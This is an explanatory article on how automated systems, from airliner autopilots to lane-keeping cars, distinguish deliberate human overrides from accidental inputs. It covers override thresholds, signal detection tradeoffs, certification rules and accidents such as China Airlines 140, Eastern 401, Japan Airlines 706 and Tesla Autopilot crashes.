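# Override channels: how automated systems and AI can tell a deliberate human correction from noise

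## What is an override channel, and in what ways can it fail?

An override channel is any means by which a person stops, corrects or takes over from an automated system while it is running. Examples include the control column of an airliner, the steering wheel of a car that keeps its own lane, the red button on a factory machine, and the word "stop" typed to an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools). Each can receive accidental input as well as deliberate commands. A pilot may bump the column with a knee while climbing into the seat during cruise, or push it on purpose after seeing another aircraft ahead. The sensor registers a force in both cases, so the designer has to decide in advance which forces will return control to the pilot.

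The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), uses nearly the same contrast. It defines an override as a crew action "intended to prevent, oppose, or alter an operation" of the flight guidance system without first switching that function off. The autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies a force consistent with an intention to overpower it, but stay engaged when a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat. This distinction is difficult to apply because the definition depends on the pilot's intention, which a force sensor can't measure directly.

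A missed override is a deliberate human correction that the system does not act on. A false trigger is an accidental or irrelevant input that the system treats as a deliberate override. A channel can also fail by detecting a deliberate input but carrying out the wrong command, because people use the same lever or button to mean several things.

### Stop, correct, take over, resume

People give at least four commands through override channels, and designs often merge them.

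Stopping a system means ending its activity and bringing it to a safe state. For a drill, that state is a standstill. A car on a motorway has to slow to a standstill first, and an aircraft in flight has no such state. Correcting a system means changing what it is doing while leaving it in charge, as when someone nudges a robot arm slightly left. Taking over moves the task to the person while the machine is still in motion, and resuming returns the task to the machine.

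The FAA notes that a small, sustained force on a control column may be inadvertent, or may come from a crew that wants to "assist" the autopilot through a manoeuvre, which is a correction. If the autopilot disengages in response, it hands the crew control that nobody asked for. The reverse mistake is just as easy to build into a system. A person means to take over, but the machine treats the input as a passing disturbance and resumes its original plan as soon as the person lets go.

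UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules for many countries, separates some of these commands in its Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. If a driver does not respond to a request to take the wheel, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally slowing at no more than 4 metres per second squared until it stands still. The system then switches off. The car may not move away without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start, so silence never counts as permission to resume. But the regulation also has the driver use the same control to switch the system on and off, so the effect of a press depends on the system's current state.

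### Who gets their way

When a person and a machine both issue commands, a rule has to decide whether the person's input, the machine's command or a mix of the two takes effect. Engineers call this arbitration. The rule also determines what happens to an input whose meaning is unclear.

The simplest rule is a hard switch, which gives full control to either the human or the machine, so an ambiguous input either has no effect or transfers all control. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), a robotics paper, describes this as all-or-none assistance and notes that roboticists also use the term "traded control" when the robot takes over a whole sub-task. Aviation applies the same idea. According to AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006), professional crews learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but in the incidents that investigators studied, pilots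 had pushed against an engaged autopilot.

Under a priority rule, the person and the software both keep issuing commands, and a fixed ranking settles conflicts. If the person ranks first, even an ambiguous input takes full effect. Other designs rank the software first. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes "minimum intervention" control, in which the software computes whether the user's command leads to an unsafe state and replaces it if so. Such a system lets a harmless bump through but overrides a deliberate command that it predicts to be dangerous, however firmly the person gives it.

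Blending mixes the two commands. The usual formula is linear:

u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

Here u_h is the human's command, u_r is the robot's, u is what the machine executes, and α is a weight between 0 (the person has full control) and 1 (the robot has it). In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence that it has inferred the person's goal, up to a cap of 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. The robot's command can still outweigh the person's. If the person commands 10 centimetres per second to the left and the robot commands 10 to the right, at α = 0.8 the arm moves right at 6. Blending gives an ambiguous input a partial effect, so an accidental bump disturbs the motion slightly and a deliberate correction is weakened.

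Choosing α is hard. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* describes the difficulty of finding a function that is neither too timid (helping only when confidence is very high) nor too aggressive, given that the confidence estimates are noisy. According to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), too little autonomy increases the user's workload, and too much weakens the user's sense of control. Who can change α also matters. In most shared control, according to *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), only the robot's controller has the initiative to adjust the operator's input. This is a problem for an override channel because the person most needs a larger share of control when the robot is confident and wrong.

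Finally, a machine can propose a step and wait until the person approves it. If the answer is unclear, it keeps waiting. This is the safest way to handle ambiguity when waiting is harmless, but it is useless in a fast-moving car.

### The threshold and the two errors

The central design choice for a hard switch is the override threshold, the level of force, duration or some other measure that an input must reach before the system yields. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, describes this choice. *Beyond detection rate*, a 2025 primer, sets out the simplest case, in which evidence varies along one scale and tends to be higher when a signal is present than when there is only noise. The observer answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion, so errors are either misses or false alarms. For an autopilot, the evidence is force, the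 signal is a deliberate push, and the criterion is the override threshold.

In an invented example, accidental pushes on a control column average 8 lb and deliberate ones 32 lb, each varying in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 lb. If the autopilot disengages at 20 lb, which is 1.5 standard deviations from each average, about 6.7% of accidental pushes disengage it and it ignores about 6.7% of deliberate ones. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. At 25 lb, a force that the FAA mentions as significant on some aircraft types, false triggers fall to about 1.7% and ignored deliberate pushes rise to 19%.

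Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, distinguish two easily confused quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two cases, measured here as the gap between their averages in standard deviations, (32 − 8)/8 = 3. The criterion is the threshold the observer uses to choose between them. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only better sensitivity reduces both.

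Where the line should go depends on how common each kind of push is and on what each mistake costs. For a push of force x, yielding is the better choice when the expected cost of ignoring it is larger than the expected cost of yielding:

p₁ · C_miss · f₁(x) > p₀ · C_false · f₀(x)

The subscript 0 stands for accidental pushes and 1 for deliberate ones. The share of all pushes that belong to each kind is p₀ or p₁, and f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the heights of the two bell curves at x. C_false is the extra cost of yielding to an accidental push compared with ignoring it; C_miss is the extra cost of ignoring a deliberate push compared with yielding. For bell curves with averages m₀ and m₁ and the same standard deviation s, the ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) equals e raised to the power (m₁ − m₀)(x − (m₀ + m₁)/2)/s². Setting the two costs equal and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the threshold with the lowest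 expected cost, x*:

x* = (m₀ + m₁)/2 + s²/(m₁ − m₀) · ln[(p₀ · C_false)/(p₁ · C_miss)]

This is Maniscalco and colleagues' reward-maximising criterion, converted into pounds. The first term is the midpoint between the averages. The logarithm raises the threshold when accidental pushes are common or false triggers are harmful, and lowers it when deliberate pushes are common or misses are harmful.

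Now suppose that accidental pushes outnumber deliberate ones 99 to 1. If a miss and a false trigger are equally bad, the logarithm is ln 99, about 4.6, and x* is about 32 lb. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false trigger, the logarithm is ln(99/1,000), about −2.3, and x* drops to about 14 lb. The table shows the results of each threshold for 10,000 pushes, of which 9,900 are accidental and 100 deliberate. Both cost columns count one false trigger as one unit.

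| Threshold | False triggers | Missed overrides | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 lb | 2,244 | 1.2 | 2,245 | about 3,500 |
| 20 lb | 661 | 6.7 | 668 | about 7,300 |
| 25 lb | 166 | 19.1 | 185 | about 19,200 |
| 32 lb | 13 | 50 | 63 | about 50,000 |

The 32 lb threshold produces the fewest total errors, so a designer who only counted errors would choose it, but it ignores half of all deliberate pushes. The 14 lb threshold misses only about one real override in a hundred, but it disengages the autopilot more than 2,000 times for no reason. That tradeoff is right only if false triggers do little harm, which may not be true close to the ground. At the midpoint of 20 lb, about seven in eight of the pushes that cross the threshold are accidental, because accidental pushes are so much more common than deliberate ones.

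The result depends on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and equal spreads are an assumption made for convenience, as Maniscalco and colleagues say of their own model. A frightened pilot may push with much more than 32 lb of force, and an injured one with much less. Still, a designer who picks any threshold implicitly assumes values for these quantities, and it seems better to write them down.

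### Buying accuracy with time

A system can reduce both errors at once by waiting for more evidence. If it averages several independent readings of the force, the expected value stays the same and the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of readings. In the invented example, two readings cut the standard deviation from 8 lb to about 5.7 lb, which lowers the rate of each error at the 20 lb threshold from 6.7% to 1.7%. Four readings lower it to about 0.13%.

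Requiring the pilot to push twice also works, provided the force threshold is lowered. Requiring two separate pushes of at least 20 lb reduces false triggers to 0.4% but raises misses to 13%, because either push may be too soft. Lowering the threshold to 16 lb for each push gives 2.5% false triggers and 4.5% misses, both lower than with a single push at a 20 lb threshold.

These figures depend on the readings being independent, but successive readings of the same push often are not. A knee resting against the column produces the same force for as long as it stays there, so averaging ten readings gives no more information than one. Requiring a push to last a minimum time filters out brief knocks but does little against a steady lean.

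Checking that an override is deliberate delays the response to it, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres during each second of delay. UNECE's lane-keeping regulation requires protection against accidental use of the off switch, and gives as examples a minimum press time, a double press, or two separate inputs at the same moment. Simultaneous inputs avoid most of the delay because the system gets the extra evidence from a second input instead of waiting for it, but the driver has to manage both actions in an emergency.

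### Detecting the override and still getting it wrong

A mode is a state of the system that determines what effect an input has. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes mode confusion as occurring when the system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. The operator then acts on a mental model, a working picture of how the machine behaves, that does not fit its actual mode.

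*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes a telephone problem that Jan Bredereke found by model checking, an automatic search through every reachable state of a formal model. Suppose a woman is on the phone with a friend who needs help. She puts the friend on hold and calls the emergency number, then tries to put the emergency operator on hold so that she can pass on the instructions. The phone does not allow it, because some systems block the hold function on emergency calls. She had no reason to expect that the key she used a minute earlier would now do nothing.

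Bolton and colleagues trace mode confusion to too little feedback about the state of the automation and a wrong understanding of how it works. People who have lost track of the mode may do something inappropriate or leave out something necessary. Both kinds of detection error lead to this confusion. A missed override leaves the person believing they have control when the machine still has it. When a false trigger disengages the automation, the person may not know that they touched anything.

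Even a correctly detected override can end the same way. Suppose a pilot moves the thrust levers against the autothrust, the system that sets engine power automatically. The FAA accepts designs in which autothrust stays safely engaged during the override and designs in which it disengages. A pilot who expects it to stay engaged, in an aircraft where it disengages, may release the levers believing that autothrust is still controlling the speed, and leave the speed uncontrolled. If the pilot expects it to disengage but it stays engaged, it may change the thrust the pilot has just set by hand.

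The FAA wants an adequate alert to the crew wherever an override disconnects the autothrust. In a memorandum on autopilots, the FAA (2022) warns that crews cannot be relied on to notice adverse autopilot behaviour from cues such as a change in attitude or engine noise alone. The US certification rule goes further and requires an indication of the current mode, including automatic changes of mode. It does not accept the position of a selector switch, which shows the mode somebody last selected even if the system has changed mode since.

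## How hard should a pilot have to push to take over from an autopilot?

Pilots normally take over from an airliner's autopilot by pressing a disconnect button on the control wheel. But pilots who are in a hurry or don't know the autopilot is on push or pull the control column instead, and manufacturers have disagreed widely about how much force should count as an override. On a Lockheed L-1011 in 1972, 15 lb could release the altitude-hold function. On a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 in 1997, the autopilot stayed engaged until the captain's pull reached about 50 lb. On the Airbus A300-600, about 33 lb was enough in most modes, but in go-around mode near the ground no amount of force would disengage the autopilot. Each of these aircraft had an accident in which the force on the column mattered or may have mattered.

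### China Airlines 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, a China Airlines A300-600R from Taipei was on final approach to Nagoya with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand while the captain monitored. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed what happened next, almost second by second, in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

At 20:14:05, at about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The small lever sits below the thrust lever's knob, and a pilot gripping the knob moves their fingers in the same direction that operates the go lever. Thrust rose, and the flight director, which shows the pilots where to steer, switched to go-around mode. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it".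 By then the aircraft was levelling off at about 1,040 feet, above its proper path to the runway.

At 20:14:18 one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which one, but they thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. Because the flight director was in go-around mode, the autopilots engaged in that mode too and commanded a climb while the first officer was pushing the column forward to descend.

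Two sets of surfaces on the tail control whether an A300's nose goes up or down. The elevators are hinged flaps that follow the column. The stabiliser is the whole horizontal tail, which turns slowly to take steady loads off the elevators, an adjustment pilots call trim. On this aircraft, a strong enough push overpowered the autopilot at the elevators because a torque limiter let its actuator slip. The push had no effect on the stabiliser, which the autopilot still controlled. So the elevators moved nose-down while the stabiliser moved nose-up, from 5.3 degrees to 12.3 degrees in about 18 seconds, close to its limit. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so a degree of stabiliser movement has considerably more effect than a degree of elevator movement.

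For a while the two roughly cancelled out. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began descending again towards the proper path. The override must have seemed to the crew to be working, although the column was strangely heavy. The cockpit recorder picked up the sound of the first officer's trim switch three times, but that switch did nothing while the autopilots were on. The captain pointed out twice that go-around mode was still active and told the first officer to keep pushing. They had probably pressed the land mode button, but it could not cancel a go-around directly.

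At 20:14:49 the first officer disconnected the autopilots. This stopped them from moving the stabiliser further but left it where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." At about 570 feet the wings met the air at too steep an angle, and an automatic protection against stalling applied full thrust, which on this aircraft pushes the nose up and so made the problem worse. The captain took over at 20:15:03 and pushed the column to its forward limit, but the nose kept rising. Eight seconds later he gave up on landing and added thrust again. The nose reached 52 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground at about 20:15:45, and seven people survived.

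The autopilots had been on for 31 seconds. The first officer controlled the elevators while the autopilot controlled the stabiliser, and the longer he pushed, the further the stabiliser moved against him. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission traced this to a design that accepted two control inputs with different objectives on the same axis without warning anyone. Pushing therefore did harm, whereas the two-error picture assumes that a missed override leaves the person no worse off than if they had not pushed.

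### Thirty-three pounds, with exceptions

Four months after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) wrote to the FAA about the A300's autopilot. According to the pilots' operating manual, which the NTSB cited, a force of about 33 lb on the column disengaged the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but no amount of force disengaged it below that height in land or go-around mode.

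The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission later gave a different account, in which the rule on the A300-600 changed twice and the aircraft that crashed had the 1988 version.

| Version | Most modes | Land mode | Go-around mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first developed | No force disengages | No force disengages | No force disengages |
| 1988 modification | 33 lb | 33 lb above 400 ft, no force below | No force at any height |
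| 1993 software | 33 lb | 33 lb above 400 ft, no force below | 33 lb above 400 ft, no force below |

According to both accounts, no push could have disengaged the autopilots on China Airlines 140 at about 1,000 feet in go-around mode. The accounts differ about land mode. If the Japanese table is right, the same push at the same height would have disengaged the autopilots in land mode, and the accidental touch of the go lever had put the aircraft in the only mode where pushing didn't work.

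The first officer was probably pushing hard enough that the autopilot would normally have disconnected at once. According to the aircraft's manual, it took about 20 kg (44 lb) of force to move the elevators nose-down against the autopilot, and they did move nose-down.

It is less clear what the crew thought a push would do, because the A300 responded differently in different modes. In most modes, a firm push disengaged the autopilot. While the aircraft was capturing the glide slope (the radio beam that marks the descent path), a push assisted the autopilot, which resumed its path when the pilot let go. In go-around mode, a push made the elevators work against the stabiliser. The investigators thought that experience with assisting the autopilot during glide slope capture may have led the crew to believe they could override the autopilots throughout an approach. The captain had also flown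 Boeing 747s and may have expected the A300 to respond as they did.

The investigators pointed out that the manual gave no criterion for when to override the autopilot. It described the ability to overpower the autopilot as protection against "abnormal behaviour", but also warned that doing so in land or go-around mode could lead to a hazardous situation. A pilot who suspected a malfunction could read this as either encouraging or forbidding an override.

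The aircraft also made no sound when the stabiliser moved. Airbus had originally included a "whooler" that sounded during stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. During certification, the British authorities asked Airbus to reduce the sound's "excessive operation" in the last moments of automatic landings. Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was in command, in every phase of flight. That left the pilots, in a dark cockpit, with a position indicator and a pair of turning wheels beside their seats to show that the stabiliser was running to its limit.

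### The earlier warnings

Airbus had already seen this fault in 1985, when the crew of an A300-600 pushed against an autopilot they apparently believed was off, and the stabiliser moved to its nose-up limit. The 1988 modification followed. At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally touched the go levers and pushed against the resulting climb, partly to spare the passengers an unpleasant pull-up. The nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered.

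The most violent case was an Interflug A310 at Moscow on 11 February 1991. Air traffic control ordered a go-around, and the crew deliberately selected go-around mode. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the control column forward to reduce the climb. The elevators went to 14 degrees nose-down and the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up. Then the autopilot disengaged, with the stabiliser still in that position and the engines at high thrust. According to the German findings, as summarised by the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the nose reached 88 degrees and the speed dropped to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again, making four climbs in all, the last to 11,755 feet. The crew still believed that the autopilot was on. They recovered after reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim.

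The NTSB described a milder event, with three pitch-ups and a near stall at the top of each, and attributed the disengagement to the climb through 1,500 feet. In the Japanese account, the autopilot switched by itself at 1,503 feet to a mode that captures a selected altitude, and in that mode the crew's continued push disengaged it. The Japanese explanation fits the table above and may be why 1,500 feet looked like the boundary. In both accounts, the crew's push didn't help while they needed it to, and it took full effect when the aircraft was badly out of trim.

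On 24 June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin offering airlines new software for the A300-600's flight control computers. With the new software, a pilot could disengage the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by applying 33 lb of force to the control column. Airbus also said the change would reduce unwanted disengagements when the pilot "takes firmly the control column", so the company was trying to reduce both missed and accidental overrides.

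Airbus classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines received the bulletin in July and decided to modify each computer when it next needed repair, but sent none for repair before the accident, ten months after the bulletin's date. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modified software would have disengaged the autopilots when the first officer pushed, and kept the aircraft out of its dangerous trim. It blamed the delay on Airbus for not clearly explaining the incidents behind the change, and on the French authorities for not making the change compulsory. The French authorities made it compulsory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to comply, while the FAA gave them 60 days.

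Below 400 feet the new software still ignored any force in land or go-around mode. Airbus argued that pilots would need only slight inputs that late in an approach, and that control forces should not become very high before landing. The NTSB was not persuaded, and the figures from Nagoya support its doubts. An aircraft flying at 140 knots down a 3-degree path takes about 32 seconds to descend the last 400 feet, and the stabiliser on China Airlines 140 needed only 18 seconds to approach its limit.

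The NTSB recommended that a specified force should disengage these autopilots at any height and in any mode. It also wanted an alert whenever the stabiliser moved. It judged that either change would probably have prevented the accident.

### Eastern 401

A sensitive autopilot can be overridden by an accidental bump. Pilots and engineers usually cite Eastern Air Lines 401 as the example, but the evidence that a bump occurred is weaker than the story's reputation suggests. The plane, a Lockheed L-1011, flew into the Everglades near Miami on 29 December 1972. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

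The crew had broken off their approach because a light failed to confirm that the nose wheel was down. They were circling at 2,000 feet at night with the autopilot on, and everyone in the cockpit was busy with the light. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), a force of 15 lb on the column could release the autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept the aircraft's attitude steady, but it no longer held the altitude. Even light movements of the column, intended or not, then changed the flight path. The engagement lever did not move. The only signs were that a light on the panel in front of the pilots went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two displays.

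The flight recorder shows a slight downward jolt of 0.04 g, 288 seconds before impact, as the captain was telling the second officer to go below and look at the nose wheel. The NTSB called it "conceivable" that the captain leaned on the column as he turned to speak and released altitude hold. The aircraft lost 100 feet before a nose-up input stopped the descent. The final descent began about two minutes later, after a series of small power reductions and slight nose-down movements of the controls.

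The NTSB also found that the aircraft's two pitch computers were mismatched, with computer A releasing altitude hold at 15 lb and computer B at 20 lb. The force required therefore depended on which autopilot was engaged, not on which pilot's column was pushed. With autopilot A engaged, a push of between 15 and 20 lb would have released altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed "ALT". The NTSB believed that the crew was using autopilot B, in which case both displays would have been correct, and concluded that the mismatch was not critical.

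The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Flight 401 crash was the crew's failure to monitor their instruments for the last four minutes. The FAA's later summary, *Lockheed Model L-1011 Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*, states that the NTSB determined the cause was an inadvertent autopilot disconnection. The NTSB was less certain about the cause and did not go as far in attributing the crash to a disconnection. The summary also states elsewhere that the reason for the descent was never determined.

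So Eastern 401 may have begun with a false trigger, but a higher threshold isn't the only thing that could have saved it. A single chime sounded when the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its altitude, and nobody remarked on it. A flashing light should have accompanied the chime, but Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed the light below 2,500 feet. Seven seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." A pilot who knows that a bump has returned control to him can deal with it in a few seconds, but this crew thought the autopilot was still controlling the altitude.

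### Japan Airlines 706

On 8 June 1997, a Japan Airlines MD-11 was descending towards Nagoya under autopilot. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the captain believed the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum speed and pulled back on the column without disconnecting the autopilot. When the pull reached about 50 lb, the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft responded abruptly to all the force the captain had built up.

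The plane pitched up and down repeatedly, and the load on the people inside swung between 2.78 times their weight downward and half their weight upward, enough to throw anyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. Four people were seriously injured, and one of them, a flight attendant, died of her injuries in February 1999.

A monitor on the MD-11 compared the elevators' actual position with the position the autopilot had commanded, rather than measuring force directly, and disengaged the autopilot when the two differed. When the NTSB contrasted the A300 with Boeing and Douglas aircraft in 1994, it listed a difference between the pilot's and the autopilot's elevator positions as one of the ways to disconnect the autopilot on the other manufacturers' aircraft. On the MD-11, this method detected the captain's pull, but the handover was a problem because a column that resists until 50 lb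 and then gives way leaves the pilot pulling with 50 lb of force on an aircraft that, in cruise, may need much less.

If the autopilot holds its position until the pilot's force reaches the threshold, a higher threshold means the pilot has built up more input by the time the autopilot releases. Counting only misses and false triggers leaves out this drawback. Pressing the disconnect button after already applying force doesn't solve the problem. On an American Airlines MD-11 in July 1996, the captain pulled on the column and then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up at 2.3 g, and four people were hurt.

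McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, held that pilots should never push or pull against an engaged autopilot, and that the force disconnection was there for emergencies. ALPA Japan's *事故調査委員会委員 加藤 晋証人に対する弁護側尋問と証言から*, a pilots' association's summary of court testimony by a member of the Japanese investigating commission, quotes the official report as describing the function as a backup in case the autopilot ran away or the disconnect button failed. A designer with that purpose has little reason to make the release gentle. But pilots who think they are about to overspeed may not distinguish their situation from the emergencies the designer had in mind, and the NTSB judged the design unacceptable.

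The captain's part in the accident is still disputed. Japan's final report concluded that he had pulled on the control wheel to curb the rising speed and so disrupted the autopilot. ALPA Japan's *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014) lists that conclusion among the report's "serious misconceptions". If ALPA Japan is right, flight 706 is a poor example of a deliberate override. The American Airlines case would still show what happens when an MD-11's autopilot disconnects while someone is pulling on the column.

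### What the US rule now requires

Writing about the MD-11 in 1999, the NTSB pointed out that neither the US certification rule for autopilots nor its accompanying guidance explained how an aircraft should respond when a pilot moves the controls with the autopilot on. The current rule, 14 CFR 25.1329, dates from 2006 and does explain this. The government's online text, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, listed no later amendment as of 10 June 2026.

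The rule does not specify a force in pounds. Its central requirement is that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. Each pilot must also have a quick disconnect control on the wheel, so that pushing is never the only way to disengage the autopilot. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a "minor transient", a disturbance that does not significantly reduce safety margins and at worst causes passengers some physical discomfort, which is much less severe than the injuries on Japan Airlines 706.

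The FAA explains how a manufacturer can comply in its circular AC 25.1329-1C, which is guidance, not law. The force that disengages the autopilot should reflect an intention to overpower it, not a bump. The FAA's example of 25 lb applies only to some aircraft types, and only outside the approach. On some aircraft it has accepted higher forces for certain approach, landing and go-around operations, to reduce nuisance disconnections. The FAA adds that the force that disengages an autopilot need not be the same as the force that moves the elevators, and that the figures for a sidestick may differ.

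Under the guidance, a sustained force too weak to disengage the autopilot must not create a hazard either. For example, the FAA says the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot in a way that makes the aircraft lurch when the autopilot disengages, a description that could fit Nagoya. A manufacturer may still build an autopilot that no force will disengage, provided that overriding it is safe even if the pilot suddenly lets go. This is looser than what the NTSB asked for in 1994, because designers can choose the threshold, or have none, as long as the result is safe whether or not the pilot's force disengages the autopilot.

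When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning that is visible, audible and distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The FAA wants the sound to continue until a pilot silences it, such as by pressing the disconnect button. This warning alone would not have helped on Eastern 401, where the autopilot changed mode but never disengaged. The guidance on mode changes is less strict. The FAA acknowledges that an indication on a display may not get a busy crew's attention, and asks manufacturers to add an alert where missing the change would be dangerous.

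It also recommends an alert before a risky handover, a principle it calls "bark before bite". If an autopilot is holding an aircraft that is badly out of trim, the crew should hear about it while the autopilot is still on, so they can put their hands on the controls and disconnect it themselves. It mentions that pilots who change aircraft types have confused the go-around button with the button that disconnects automatic thrust. The Nagoya investigators thought the first officer may have made this mistake.

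### Why the limit changes near the ground

There is a good case for requiring more force during an approach than in cruise. Pilots rest their hands on the controls as the runway gets closer, ready to take over, and a firm grip in rough air can register as a push, so accidental pushes become more common. An unwanted disconnection also does more harm during an approach. A surprised crew has minutes to respond at 35,000 feet, but only seconds at 200 feet during an automatic landing in fog, when it may not be able to see the runway. In the threshold formula, both differences raise the best threshold.

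But a missed override also does more harm near the ground, and for the same reason, since there is less time and height in which to recover. These effects move the limit in opposite directions, so it isn't obvious how far it should rise. The formula does not support a limit that no force can reach. With the invented figures used earlier for accidental and deliberate pushes, ignoring a 44 lb push makes sense only if accidental pushes, weighted by the harm of yielding to them, outweigh deliberate ones by more than 8,000 to one. Ignoring every push, however hard, would require an infinite ratio. The first officer at Nagoya also kept pushing for half a minute, and accidental pushes rarely last that long.

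Another drawback of a limit that depends on the phase of flight is that pilots have to know which phase the autopilot is in. The crew of China Airlines 140 knew that go-around mode was on, because the captain said so twice, but they seem not to have known that it changed what a push would do. A pilot who learns in cruise that a firm push disengages the autopilot will wrongly expect the same on approach, and will probably discover the mistake only when they need to take over.

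Some of this conflict disappears if the autopilot has a response between ignoring a push and handing over the aircraft. In 1994, the NTSB found switches on Boeing and Douglas aircraft that cut off the electric trim when a pilot moved the column in the opposite direction. Briefly stopping the trim after an accidental bump does little harm, so these switches can be far more sensitive than the disconnection mechanism. On China Airlines 140, such a switch could have stopped the stabiliser near 5 degrees, leaving the first officer with a heavy column but an aircraft he could still fly.

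## What happens when a driver overrides a car without meaning to?

Many cars now steer themselves within a lane while the driver supervises, and turning the steering wheel firmly is a common way to take over. Drivers can also do this by accident, and they have little time to notice because a car in a motorway lane has only about a metre to spare on each side.

The fullest public evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot. Its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control maintains the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and its Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a "level 2" system on the scale published by SAE, an engineering standards body. That means it can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the car.

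### One sensor for two questions

A level 2 car has to detect whether the driver is paying attention and whether the driver wants to take over. Many cars, including older Teslas, try to detect both by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A little torque suggests that someone is holding the wheel, so the car doesn't issue a reminder. A lot of torque suggests that the driver wants to steer, so the car lets the driver take over.

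Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, a hand resting on one side with a force of 10 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a litre of water, produces 1.9 newton-metres. The sensor gives the same reading, 3.8 newton-metres, for a driver who pulls with 20 N to avoid something on the road and a driver who leans on the wheel with 20 N while reaching for a bag. A careful driver who holds the wheel evenly with both hands may produce almost no torque, because the two sides cancel out, so the car may treat this driver as absent.

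The designer therefore needs two thresholds for the force a driver applies to the wheel. Above the lower one, the car counts the driver as present, and above the upper one, the driver overrides the steering assistance. A driver who wants to keep the assistance on has to stay between the two, and someone who responds to a reminder by tugging the wheel too hard will switch it off by accident. Raising the upper threshold makes this less likely, but a deliberate takeover then requires more effort. Lowering the lower threshold makes the car more likely to mistake a limp hand, or a weight hung on the wheel, for a sign of attention.

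Holding the wheel is weak evidence of attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reports in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that drivers crashed while using Autopilot even though they met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. Drivers didn't brake, or braked less than a second before the crash, in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish how the driver responded to a hazard.

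### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA's inquiry began in August 2021 with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. The agency expanded it in June 2022, under the number EA22002, and reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489, often because there was too little data or another driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost traction, for example on a wet road. In the other 111, nearly a quarter, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on.

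Investigators analysed 55 of these 111 crashes in detail, using video, event data recorders and the cars' logs. The evidence for the other 56 is weaker, because investigators relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. None of the 111 was fatal, and the 55 analysed in detail injured one person.

In some of the 55 crashes, the driver's steering exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, the driver turned the wheel intermittently, enough to change the car's heading. The car then generally ran off the road without involving any other vehicle. In 43 of the 55 (78%), less than five seconds passed between the override and the crash.

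That is plausible because a lane leaves little room. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre lane, has 0.9 metres on either side. At 110 km/h, a car pointing one degree off the lane's direction moves sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in less than two seconds. In five seconds it travels about 150 metres along the road.

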